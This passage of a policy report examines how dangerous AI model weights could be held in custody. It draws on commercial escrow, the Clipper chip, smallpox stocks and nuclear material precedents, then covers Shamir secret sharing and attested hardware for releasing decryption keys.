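A private agreement cannot excuse the agent from a valid court order, but it can require the agent to warn the other parties, ask the judge to let experts examine the model inside the vault, and use every available appeal before giving up a copy. Better protection would require a law, because a government that wanted the model for its own purposes might get past all these steps, especially if the vault was in its territory.

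### Fees and liability

Escrow London can cancel an agreement over unpaid fees, or resign for any reason with 60 days' notice. For the next 60 days the supplier can collect the deposit, and after that the agent may delete it. If a dangerous model were held under these terms, its developer could get it back after a bill went unpaid. An agent holding such a model should have to stay on until a successor has taken over, and delete the weights if no suitable successor can be found.

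The developer should pay for storage because it created the danger, but it should not pay through annual fees, which it could threaten to withhold. It could instead put the expected cost into a separate fund on the day of the deposit. Escrow London's template allows the agent to do other work for the developer, but the agreement should prohibit this.

Liability is probably the hardest term to negotiate. Escrow London limits its total liability to the annual fees. With Codekeeper's lowest price, the same limit would be about $7,200, far less than the damage a stolen model could do. Escrow London's limit doesn't apply to death or injury caused by negligence, so even with terms this favorable, an agent could face enormous claims after a biological attack. Few firms would accept this risk, and insurers might not either.

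Liability rules for escrow could follow the example of nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 US law, requires plant operators to carry insurance and limits their total liability for an accident. Later amendments added a shared industry fund. Developers could finance a similar fund for escrow agents, with the government covering the largest losses. The developer should keep some liability after the deposit, because otherwise it would have little reason to pay more for a careful agent.

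### Who could act as the agent

No escrow agent is publicly known to have accepted a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on terms that prevent its developer from using it. The table compares four kinds of organization that might do so.

| Possible agent | Independence | Security | Ability to run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial escrow firm | No stake in the model's success, but depends on fees | Vaults and encryption designed for business software | Can test ordinary software, but would need specialists and many more chips |
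| Non-profit research group | No shareholders, but may depend on developers for access to models | Usually no guarded site of its own | Often has skilled testers, but few have enough chips |
| Auditing firm | Has professional duties, but its clients pay it | Used to confidential records, not to attacks by foreign states | Would need to hire specialists |
| Public AI safety institute | Independent of developers, but part of a government | Could use the state's secure facilities | Already tests leading models, but may need outside computing power |

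Commercial firms have the most experience with escrow, but mostly for less dangerous deposits. Pinsent Masons describes the vaults of NCC, a large British escrow company, as having monitoring, intruder alarms and fire protection. These measures are a reasonable defense against burglars, but a foreign intelligence service might bribe an employee or tamper with the equipment before it arrived.

A public institute is the most plausible escrow agent if researchers need to keep studying the model, but this would be a form of government control. CAISI, for example, belongs to the same department that restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Even an institute that tests models impartially could find it difficult to refuse a minister or an intelligence agency that wanted a copy.

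The ability to run the model matters much less if nobody plans to run it after the initial check. In that case, the best arrangement may be for a specialist storage company to guard the encrypted weights, a separate body to keep the key, and a public institute to do the testing. A non-profit could sit on the panel that approves requests without needing a vault or a data center.

### The Clipper chip

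The most useful historical test of escrow for sensitive material is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government wanted people to have strong encryption but also wanted wiretaps to remain possible, so it kept a way to decrypt the calls made with every chip.

As the Department of Justice (1994) explained, each chip had its own 80-bit key, split into two components that were useless separately. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would keep one, and a division of the Treasury the other. To get them, an agency had to identify the chip, certify its legal authority for a wiretap and state how long that authority lasted. A government lawyer also had to vouch for the request. A device then combined the components and was supposed to lose the ability to decrypt the calls when the wiretap authority ended.

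Like a hazard escrow agreement, this arrangement had two custodians, neither of which could act alone, and written conditions for release. But both custodians belonged to the executive branch, as did the federal agencies that wanted the keys. NIST acknowledged that a government working group was considering alternative escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments.

China's planned identity system for AI agents, which are programs that act on people's behalf, has the same limitation. It relies on two custodians under one government, which offers good protection against a corrupt official but not much against the government itself. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe how one state agency would know who a person is while another would know which program belongs to that person. They accept that the government could defeat this split if it were able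 to compel both agencies, though they argue that the two demands would at least leave a record. Some of them work for organizations behind the system, so this admission is more persuasive than their defense of it.

NIST reported that nearly all the comments it received from industry and individuals opposed the Clipper standard, though it thought many critics had misunderstood or disbelieved the promise that use would be voluntary. The government approved it anyway in February 1994. Few people outside government bought Clipper devices, and within a few years officials had moved on to other proposals for access to keys.

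Clipper probably failed mainly because users had nothing to gain. Someone who bought a Clipper phone accepted a risk of surveillance that other encryption products didn't pose, and by 1997 more than 800 encryption products existed worldwide. Hazard escrow has a similar weakness if it is voluntary, because the developer bears the burden and most of the benefit goes to other people. But a law requiring hazard escrow would be easier to enforce than one requiring escrow for encryption, since it would apply to a handful of large companies instead of millions of telephone users.

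Clipper also had a technical flaw. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could make the chip send false escrow information that passed the system's check. The call would stay encrypted, but the government couldn't use the escrowed key to decrypt it. A developer could similarly deposit the wrong weights, so an escrow agent has to test the contents of a deposit and not just check its label.

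### A store of keys as a target

Blaze also wrote the best-known critique of key escrow with ten other specialists. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) argued that a collection of keys is worth far more effort to attack than any single user's messages. Greed, ideology or blackmail might also lead an insider to misuse the keys. Splitting each key reduces these risks, but it at least doubles the agents' costs, and the reassembled key is a new weak point.

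The argument about targets applies to model weights, but its strength depends on how many models the agent holds. A vault containing dangerous models from every leading developer would be an exceptionally valuable target. If the vault held only one model, it might be no more attractive than the developer's own data center, and there would be fewer places to attack if the developer had really given up its copies. If the developer had secretly kept a copy, escrow would have made theft easier by adding another place to steal the model from.

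The danger from insiders carries over fully to model escrow, and the consequences could be worse. If encryption keys are stolen, users can protect their future messages by changing to new keys, but nobody can make stolen weights stop working.

Abelson and colleagues also praise systems that destroy the key to a conversation as soon as it ends, because nobody can steal a destroyed key. The case for deleting a dangerous model relies on the same reasoning.

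Their other objections apply much less to hazard escrow. The government wanted keys within two hours, at any time of day, for potentially more than 17,000 US law enforcement agencies. Abelson and colleagues expected such a system to cover hundreds of billions of keys and concluded that nobody knew how to build it securely. A hazard agent might have fewer than a dozen deposits and several weeks to consider each request.

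Secrecy was another problem with the government's plan, because the owner of a key, the person most likely to object to misuse, could not find out that an agent had released it. A hazard agreement can require that the developer and the regulator be notified of every request. Abelson and colleagues accept that a business may want a way to recover its own stored data, and that a few people who know one another can control that process. Guarding one withdrawn model is more like business data recovery than like wiretapping across a whole country.

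### Escrow between states

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss escrow as a way to prevent a war. In their scenario, the United States is about to develop AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, and a rival considers attacking first. To reassure the rival, the United States could deposit money, computing resources or other assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke a promise of restraint. Patell and Guest consider the idea speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept it today.

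In the paper's plan, the deposit is a bond that gives the United States a reason to keep its promise. Hazard escrow instead puts the dangerous thing itself out of reach, so the three difficulties the paper identifies apply to model weights to different degrees.

It is difficult to decide when to return the deposit. If the agreement sets a date, the United States could wait until it has its assets back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest returning the assets only long after some milestone in AI development, which would at least give rivals time to negotiate or catch up. They also suggest a deposit that could last indefinitely, in which the United States installs AI chips in a country it doesn't control and uses them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them.

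A developer could wait out a fixed date in the same way, so a hazard agreement should make the model's return depend on evidence of safety rather than a set date. As with the remote chips, an agent could run the model on its own machines, let the developer use it for approved work, and cut off access after a violation. That would suit a model that is safe enough for restricted use, but not one that nobody should run.

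The date of the deposit matters more for weights than for money, because a developer that has a month before the handover could make hidden copies or use the model's answers to train a successor. The handover should therefore follow the shutdown as quickly as possible, even if the lawyers haven't finished the contract.

The size of the deposit is also a problem for Patell and Guest. A sum large enough to deter a country from using overwhelming power might be politically impossible, while an acceptable one could become trivial once AI had made the country much richer. They mention increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artifacts.

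Hazard escrow mostly avoids this problem if the developer has no other copy, because the deposit doesn't have to outweigh what the developer could gain from the model. A developer that has kept a copy loses almost nothing if it loses the deposit. The parties could add a cash bond to discourage cheating, but the bond would have to outweigh the developer's potential gain, and even $100 million would mean little to a company as valuable as OpenAI.

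Seizure is the difficulty that applies most directly to weights. A country with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the third party could destroy the assets as soon as it saw the country attack a rival, so the country would have to attack the rival and the third party at once. A developer, or a government acting for it, might likewise try to take back a deposited model, perhaps using a newer model able to hack through the agent's defenses.

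An escrow agent can destroy an encryption key much faster than it can destroy a warehouse full of chips, so in principle it could respond to an attack more quickly, but only once it notices the attack. Theft of weights is harder to notice than theft of chips because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place. The agent might go on guarding the originals for years without knowing that anyone else had the model.

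## Depositing the model with an international body

An international custodian would put a dangerous model beyond the control of any single government, including the developer's own. The custodian would have no army that could use the model for hacking, and officials from several countries would have to agree before anyone could run it.

Foreign governments have good reason to want an international body to hold the model. Leaving the weights with a private American company might not reassure a rival like the one in Patell and Guest's scenario. When DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers linked the company's abilities to American state power. A promise from the US government not to use a model would also have limited value, because officials leave office and a government's aims can change once it can dominate its rivals.

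International organizations usually have immunity from national courts, and the treaties that grant it also protect their property from search and seizure. As a result, a judge in the developer's country could order a private escrow agent, but not an international custodian, to hand over the weights.

The main drawbacks are slowness and weaker secrecy. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) warns that an international project would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one, and that involving more countries could make information harder to protect. Slowness is acceptable in a custodian that stores one withdrawn model, but spies among its staff would still be a concern.

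No international body has publicly taken custody of an advanced AI model. The best evidence on how such custody might work comes from the arrangements for holding the smallpox virus and nuclear material.

### Smallpox in two laboratories

After the World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed in 1980 that smallpox had been eradicated, laboratories still had samples of the virus. The samples were dangerous. In 1978 the virus had escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer.

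About 75 laboratories reported holding the smallpox virus in the mid-1970s. WHO asked laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to an approved center. By the mid-1980s, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999), all known stocks were in two centers, one in the United States and one in Russia. The American stock is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the Russian stock is now at Vector, a research center in Siberia.

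WHO had to rely on governments to report any smallpox virus they held, because it couldn't search their laboratories. In 1999 its expert committee still wanted member states to reconfirm that they had none.

WHO inspects both stores and must approve research with the live virus, but it doesn't run either store. This probably made the arrangement easier for the two superpowers to accept, since neither had to give its stock to the other. But the arrangement offered little protection against the custodians. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program, later said the Soviet Union had secretly produced large quantities of smallpox virus for use as a weapon. Inspecting the official store wouldn't have revealed a secret stock elsewhere.

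Independent experts are supposed to inspect each laboratory every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that they usually visit after the laboratory has shut down for maintenance and decontamination, so they can enter areas that are hard to reach while staff are handling live virus. WHO publishes their reports after removing sensitive details. The inspections have not always been on time. More than four and a half years passed between the visits to the Russian laboratory in early 2019 and October 2023.

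The arrangement was tested in 2026, when the United States left WHO. According to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the withdrawal took effect on January 22, after the country had stopped its funding and withdrawn its staff. WHO inspectors still visited the Atlanta laboratory that spring, and WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing that needed immediate correction. The visit is encouraging, but it depended on the cooperation of a country that was no longer a WHO member.

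### Why nobody has destroyed the virus

WHO's experts recommended in 1986 that the two laboratories destroy the remaining smallpox virus, and in 1990 they proposed a deadline of December 31, 1993. After scientists objected, the experts suggested June 1995, but WHO's executive board postponed the decision. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, then chose June 1999, subject to another vote.

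In a 1998 survey, 79 of WHO's 191 member states replied. Of those, 74 favored destroying the virus, one opposed it, and four were undecided. The nine experts were more divided, with five wanting destruction by the 1999 deadline, two wanting eventual destruction with a review in five years, and two wanting to keep the virus because it might one day yield useful knowledge.

The Assembly kept the virus for further research, which it had expected to finish by the end of 2002. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorized "further, temporary, retention" because the work was incomplete. In 2011 the United States sought another extension. *WHA defers to 2014 decision on smallpox virus stocks destruction* (Lim, 2011), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes contentious talks that ended with the Assembly postponing the decision for three years.

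The research did produce a useful drug. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that US regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, in July 2018. That September, most of WHO's advisers thought vaccine developers needed live virus only for the studies already approved. They disagreed about whether diagnostic tests still required it, but most wanted to keep it for developing antiviral drugs, particularly one that worked differently from tecovirimat.

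They now also cite mpox, a related disease, as a reason to keep the virus. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* records that the Assembly endorsed continued retention in 2024 and plans a review by 2029. In 2029, it will be more than 35 years since the first deadline for destroying the virus.

Some of the delay reflects sincere scientific disagreement. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, cites a 2010 review for WHO that concluded the stocks served no essential public health purpose. But the custodians also had an interest in the outcome. Grant, in *Researchers*, reports that a CDC scientist, Inger Damon, led a trio who argued for postponing destruction. They may well have been right about the research, but their field depended on the virus.

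The procedure also favored keeping the virus, because the laboratories could go on storing it unless governments agreed to destroy it. A withdrawn AI model would probably be kept just as long under the same rule, because researchers can nearly always think of another experiment to run on it.

### The forgotten vials

In June 2014, workers in the United States found 16 old vials that they thought might contain smallpox. Worthy News' *Vials of smallpox virus found where they shouldn’t have been* reports that the vials were in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland, where staff were preparing to move a laboratory. Six of the vials contained live virus. One of the strains was previously unknown, so the official collections had not included it.

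The vials had probably been there since the 1950s. If the two official laboratories had destroyed their stocks in 1993, these six vials would have survived.

Staff moved the vials securely to the authorized laboratory in Atlanta, where scientists tested them and sequenced the virus. They then destroyed the samples in front of WHO biosafety staff and other witnesses. That January, South Africa had destroyed its stored fragments of smallpox DNA in front of similar witnesses. In both cases the witnesses could confirm that these samples were destroyed, but not that nobody had others.

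Scientists can also make a virus related to smallpox without an old sample. In 2016 WHO's advisers learned that researchers had built one, horsepox, from synthetic DNA. WHO's rules allow only the two official laboratories to hold more than 20% of the smallpox virus's genetic material, and prohibit anyone from trying to make the live virus from DNA.

WHO also keeps vaccine in case custody fails. In 2019 it had 2.8 million doses in Switzerland and pledges of 27 million more from member states. An AI custodian could prepare similarly by helping software companies fix the flaws that a withdrawn model had found.

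### An unused power over nuclear material

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency, which would store and protect it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded four years later with a more limited version of this power.

Article XII of the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute lets the agency require countries to deposit surplus plutonium or enriched uranium with it "in order to prevent stockpiling". This power applies only to projects the IAEA supports and to arrangements in which governments have asked for its safeguards, which are checks that material isn't going into weapons. If a country asks for its deposit back for peaceful use, the agency must return it promptly, under the same safeguards. Another article requires the agency to protect stored material from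 forcible seizure and to avoid concentrating large amounts in one country or region.

The IAEA has never used the deposit power. Many governments expected plutonium to become a valuable reactor fuel and didn't want to ask an international agency before using their own supply. From 1978 to 1982 an expert group tried to design an international plutonium store, but its members couldn't agree on what counted as surplus or how freely a country could take its material back.

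Governments found inspections much easier to accept. Under safeguards, a country keeps its nuclear material while IAEA inspectors measure it, seal containers and return to check them. This works reasonably well when the main worry is that someone will secretly divert the material. It offers less protection against a government that expels the inspectors and openly keeps the material.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

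The IAEA does own one large store of uranium. It keeps about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, suitable for power stations but not for bombs, at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. A country whose supply has been cut off can buy from this fuel bank at the market price if it can't get uranium commercially and has met its safeguards obligations.

Like ordinary software escrow, the fuel bank protects customers if a supplier fails. Countries with a reliable backup also have less reason to build enrichment plants, which could make material for weapons. No country had bought any of the bank's uranium by 2025. This is weak evidence about whether the release rules work, though a fuel bank can provide reassurance without making a sale.

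Setting it up took thirteen years, and a developer that discovers a dangerous model can't wait that long for a place to deposit it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, pledged the first $50 million in 2006, on condition that governments add $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the plan in 2010, Kazakhstan signed the hosting agreement in 2015, and the first uranium arrived in 2019.

### Iran's uranium

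Iran's shipment of uranium to Russia in 2015 is a closer parallel to removing a dangerous model. A nuclear agreement with six powers required Iran to reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. That December a ship took about 11 tonnes to Russia, and Iran received natural uranium in exchange. The IAEA then confirmed that the remaining stock was within the limit.

Russia was a convenient destination because it already had far more enriched uranium than it needed. The shipment deprived Iran of material it could have enriched further for a weapon, but added almost nothing to Russia's military power. An advanced AI model would be much harder to place with a foreign government, because a country able to guard and run it would probably also want to use it.

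Removing the enriched uranium didn't stop Iran from producing more. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than the material it shipped out in 2015. After Israeli and American attacks that month, the agency lost the access it needed to verify where this uranium was.

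Russian officials offered in 2025 and again in early 2026 to take Iran's new stock. Even if Iran accepted, inspectors would first have to find and measure the material.

### Proposals for AI

Three proposals for international control of advanced AI differ widely in how they would handle model weights. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Forethought, a research organization, models its plan on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, would halt progress toward superintelligence until it could be made safe.

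| Proposal | Who would hold or control the model | Who would decide | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The consortium, in secure facilities | Member states collectively | Narrow AI stays legal, while a moratorium stops other advanced development |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founding members, each with part of the encrypted weights | Weighted votes, with 52% for the United States | No duty to surrender them |
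| MIRI's draft treaty | A coalition monitors the chips that run models | An executive council, at first the United States and China | Current safe uses continue |

The proposed consortium MAGIC comes closest to a single international repository for dangerous models. *Taking control* (2023) describes closed facilities, an isolated network, security clearances and strict access rules. But the consortium's main job would be to develop new AI, and banning development elsewhere wouldn't by itself remove existing models from companies' disks. Collective support from member states also leaves open how many of them must agree before staff can run a stored model.

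Forethought gives much more detail, though it calls its plan a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Its proposed project would hire one or more companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If the technology allows, each country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt them.

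Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would have 52%, enough to make most decisions alone, and the other founders would share 15%. Releasing weights or deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Forethought gives other countries influence over only a few decisions so that the United States might accept the plan.

The voting rules may let the United States approve the release of a model by itself. Forethought's draft treaty mentions the two-thirds vote for major decisions but not the separate agreement of six founders. Companies could buy up to 23% of the project but would get no votes. If they bought the full 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. The split encryption would then be the only remaining check on release.

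The encryption also creates a problem for Washington, because any six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without American consent, even though the United States could block the decision in a vote. Forethought also proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the United States and giving leaders from every founding member access to switches that can shut down the project's data centers.

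Concentrating the model in one alliance may not reassure countries outside it. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* says that foreign governments might use threats to make a single leading country share its weights. It considers this somewhat less likely to work against a consortium, which would be more powerful and could control the whole semiconductor supply chain. Forethought would invite China to join later, but the chance to buy a minority share might do little to reassure a government that fears American control.

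MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would involve China from the start. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Coalition governments would move AI chips into monitored facilities and check how people used them. The initial council would include only the United States and China, so each would presumably need the other's consent. This would prevent either from taking over the system but could also block an urgent decision.

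The training ban could make existing weights more valuable. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took roughly four to five times the permitted computing to train. If a treaty stopped developers from training comparable models, someone who had kept a dangerous one could have a model that competitors weren't allowed to rebuild. The coalition would therefore need rules for storing or deleting dangerous existing models, as well as limits on new ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

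### How far the precedents apply

Nuclear custody depends on being able to measure the material handed over. Inspectors can weigh a cylinder of uranium, test its contents and later check that its seal is intact. A country that ships its uranium away no longer has it, but a developer can deliver a perfect copy of a model and keep another. Inspecting the delivered copy would not reveal the one kept, so states would need other ways to check for remaining copies.

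Smallpox is a better comparison because virus samples, like model files, can be multiplied. A laboratory worker could take a tiny amount from a vial and grow more without changing the official vial count. WHO's inspectors therefore look at who has access, how staff handle the virus and how well the building contains it. An AI custodian would need similar checks, although copying a file takes much less skill and equipment than growing a virus.

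A successful AI model is harder to hand over than smallpox virus because it earns money. The two countries that hold the virus resisted giving it up even though it earns them nothing. A developer could lose billions of dollars by surrendering a successful model, and its government might lose a military advantage. Iran received natural uranium in return for the enriched uranium it gave up, and an agreement on AI might likewise have to offer compensation or supervised access to a safer version of the model.

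A model may also lose value quickly as competitors catch up. Its owner could then become more willing to surrender it, but by that point the deposit might not protect anyone. Governments would need to choose the site, train the staff and agree on the rules before a dangerous model appeared. The fuel bank took years to open, which is a good reason to start with a small facility that can accept one encrypted disk.

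The smallpox arrangement suggests that governments would accept inspected national stores more readily than an international vault. But if a model were kept in a national store, the host government could physically seize the weights and run them. Storing the decryption key in another country would reduce this risk, as long as neither the host nor its allies could get the key.

The custodian should also need a new vote to keep a model beyond a fixed date. If the vote failed, staff would delete the weights unless a court or regulator still needed them as evidence. Smallpox has stayed in freezers for decades under the opposite rule, which keeps the stocks until governments agree to destroy them. With a vote required to keep the model, researchers would have to show that the next experiment was worth the continued risk. Governments that want the model for themselves would still try to extend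 the deadline, but a deadlock shouldn't be enough to extend it.

Finally, the agreement needs a safe way to report forgotten copies. An engineer who finds an old checkpoint on a backup drive may hide it if reporting it would lead to prosecution. The custodian could accept accidentally found copies without penalty, compare them with the deposited model, and destroy them in front of witnesses. Such an amnesty could recover some copies that were kept by accident, though people who deliberately kept one would probably not come forward.

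## Dividing control with cryptography and secure hardware

Any organization that holds a dangerous model could misuse it. Choosing a more trustworthy holder lowers this risk, but the public still depends on one organization staying honest and competent for as long as the model is dangerous. If several organizations must cooperate to run the model, it can be misused only if several of them fail at once.

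Divided control works best when the holders want different things. A developer that needs revenue and a regulator that would be blamed for an accident are less likely to agree on a reckless release than two departments of the same government. Dividing control also causes delays and makes it more likely that someone loses something essential.

### Encrypting the weights and sharing the key

The holders can encrypt the model and guard the key instead of dividing the model itself. A 256-bit key, which is short enough to write on a card, can encrypt a two-terabyte file of weights. A storage company can then keep the encrypted file.

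Cutting the key into five pieces would be a poor way to share it. Each piece would be about 51 bits long, so four holders who pooled theirs would need to try only about two quadrillion possibilities for the fifth, which a well-equipped attacker could do. Losing two pieces would also make the model unrecoverable.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method of secret sharing that avoids both problems. It relies on the fact that three points at different horizontal positions determine a parabola. To require three holders to cooperate, someone picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each holder a different point on it. Any three holders can work out the curve and find the secret. Two holders can't, because parabolas through their two points cross the axis at every possible height.

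Suppose the key is the number 6. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17, so 20 becomes 3. The person setting up the scheme picks two random numbers, here 4 and 3, and uses the formula 6 + 4x + 3x² to calculate a share for each holder.

| Holder | x | 6 + 4x + 3x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Regulator | 2 | 26 | 9 |
| Auditor | 3 | 45 | 11 |
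| Foreign institute | 4 | 70 | 2 |
| Court | 5 | 101 | 16 |

The developer, regulator and auditor combine their shares by taking three times the first, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives 39 − 27 + 11 = 23, and dividing 23 by 17 leaves a remainder of 6, which is the key. Other groups of three get the same answer with different multipliers.

If only the developer and regulator cooperate, they can calculate 39 − 27 = 12, so they know the key is 12 plus the auditor's share. But that share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each would give a different key. All 17 keys remain equally likely, so a faster computer wouldn't help. A real scheme works the same way but uses a prime number larger than any 256-bit key.

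Secret sharing is an established technique. In 2010 ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names and addresses, adopted it for backups of the key that secures the domain name system. Seven people from different countries hold shares, and five of them must cooperate to recover the key.

The machine that first encrypts the weights has the whole key, and anyone who controls it could keep a copy. The five holders would therefore want to watch the encryption and see the machine destroyed afterwards.

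### A three-of-five arrangement

Any three of the five holders can release a model, so blocking a release takes three refusals. This prevents one or two obstructive or absent holders from blocking a legitimate request. It also means that the developer and regulator, who may know most about the danger, can't stop the auditor, institute and court from unlocking the model.

Three holders who collude can rebuild the key without the other two finding out. They also need the encrypted file, so it helps if a separate company stores it and notifies all five holders before giving anyone a copy.

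A greater weakness is that four of the group's members are probably in the same country. A government that could compel the developer, regulator and auditor to cooperate would have enough shares. Raising the threshold to four wouldn't help, because the court would supply the fourth share. The parties could instead add a second layer of encryption with a key that only the foreign institute holds. The institute could then block any release, but it could also make the model unrecoverable by losing its key. Adding more foreign holders would avoid relying so heavily on one.

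If three shares are lost, the remaining two reveal nothing and nobody can decrypt the model. As long as no readable copy exists, this amounts to deletion, which is a fairly safe failure for a dangerous model. Any three holders could also delete the model deliberately by destroying their shares.

If two shares are lost, the three remaining holders can still unlock the model, but any one of them can now block access, so they should replace the missing shares quickly. They can issue a complete new set without changing the key by choosing another random parabola through the same secret. Old shares don't work with new ones, so regular replacement also protects against a thief who steals one share a year, as long as the holders erase the old set.

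A dishonest holder can also submit a false share. If the auditor submits 12 instead of 11, the calculation gives 7, which is the wrong key. The others will notice when the file doesn't decrypt, but if the auditor has seen their shares, it can use its real one to calculate the right key alone. The holders should therefore enter their shares into a machine whose contents none of them can read.

### What happens when the key is rebuilt

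Secret sharing protects a model only while its weights are encrypted. Once a computer has rebuilt the key and decrypted the weights, whoever controls that computer can copy them and no longer needs anyone's share. The people holding shares could therefore permanently lose control of the model after a single approved research session.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes splitting a model's weights between two parties or data centers so that neither holds all of them. A country could run most of the model itself, while an internationally monitored center ran a small but crucial part, such as one layer of the network. If the center stopped, the model could not run. However, someone with all the other layers might be able to train a replacement for the missing one at a small fraction of the original training cost.

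Computers can also run a model on encrypted or secret-shared weights, so that no machine ever holds the weights in readable form. This is still far too slow for the largest models. It is more practical to use a computer whose operator can't read the memory that holds the weights.

### How attested hardware releases a key

Chip makers already sell processors with such protected areas, known as trusted execution environments. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that the processor isolates part of its memory, and in many designs encrypts it, so that even a cloud company's operating system can't read it. The chip also contains a secret from which it derives a signing key, and the manufacturer certifies that key. Anyone who receives a report signed with the key can check that it came from a genuine chip.

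Before releasing a model, its holders approve the software that will run it and record a measurement of that software, which is a cryptographic fingerprint. The machine then has to prove that it is running the same software:

1. The machine loads the software into protected memory and asks the key broker for a challenge, a random number that works only once.
2. The chip measures the software and signs a report containing the measurement, the challenge and a new public key. The matching private key stays in protected memory.
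3. The broker checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificates, and makes sure that nobody has revoked them.
4. The broker compares the measurement with the approved one and confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the public key in the report and sends it to the machine.
6. The software uses its private key to recover the model's key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.

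The challenge prevents someone from reusing an old report. The public key protects against an impostor that forwards a report from an approved machine, because the impostor couldn't decrypt the key it received.

In a three-of-five arrangement, each holder could act as the broker for its own share, checking the attestation report and sending the share directly to the protected memory, where the software would rebuild the key. A dishonest auditor could still submit a false share, but would no longer see the other holders' shares. Secret sharing and attestation are both available today, but no developer is publicly known to have put a frontier model under this kind of joint control.

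### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's draft standard, released in September 2026, applies these steps to model weights to protect them from the customer who runs them. Most confidential computing for AI has a different purpose. For example, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a service designed to hide customers' data from the company that supplies the model.

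The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements and the evidence the hardware must provide. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE chief platform officer Imran Siddique explains that the model's builder and its custodian both sign the manifest. The custodian operates the key broker, which accepts only a manifest it already trusts, so a customer can't substitute a more permissive one. The software must also renew its permission at set intervals, and if it fails to, it must stop answering requests and wipe the key.

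Siddique demonstrates the check with two requests. The broker releases a key to the approved software and refuses one to a modified version, whose measurement isn't on the list. Both requests use invented evidence and a placeholder key, and the example involves no model weights or secure hardware.

The same limitation applies to the standard's 91 conformance tests. Help Net Security reports that 32 are at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. Siddique describes them as a self-test that covers signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and records of derivatives. The program passes all 91, but the tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on graphics chips, which do most of the computation when a large model runs. Passing them is good evidence that the program follows its own rules, but almost no evidence that it can protect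 weights on a real machine.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI, and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Matching builds make it easier to check that a program came from the published code, but that code can still have flaws. The hardware runs are more relevant, but the report of them is a vendor's account of its own product. The foundation that published Siddique's article isn't fully independent either, since OPAQUE (2026) announced in July that it had joined the foundation.

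Siddique acknowledges that a measurement shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. If the holders approve a program that can export weights, the weights can still be exported even though attestation confirms that the approved program is running. Someone therefore has to review the code before the holders approve it. The Weight Custody Manifest is a working prototype for part of this process, and its specification hasn't reached version 1.0.

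### When a genuine signature is not enough

OPAQUE also acknowledges that attestation fails if an attacker has already extracted a chip's signing key. The attacker can then sign a false report that the broker can't distinguish from a real one. The report could describe approved software running in protected memory when the attacker is actually waiting to receive the model's key on an ordinary computer.

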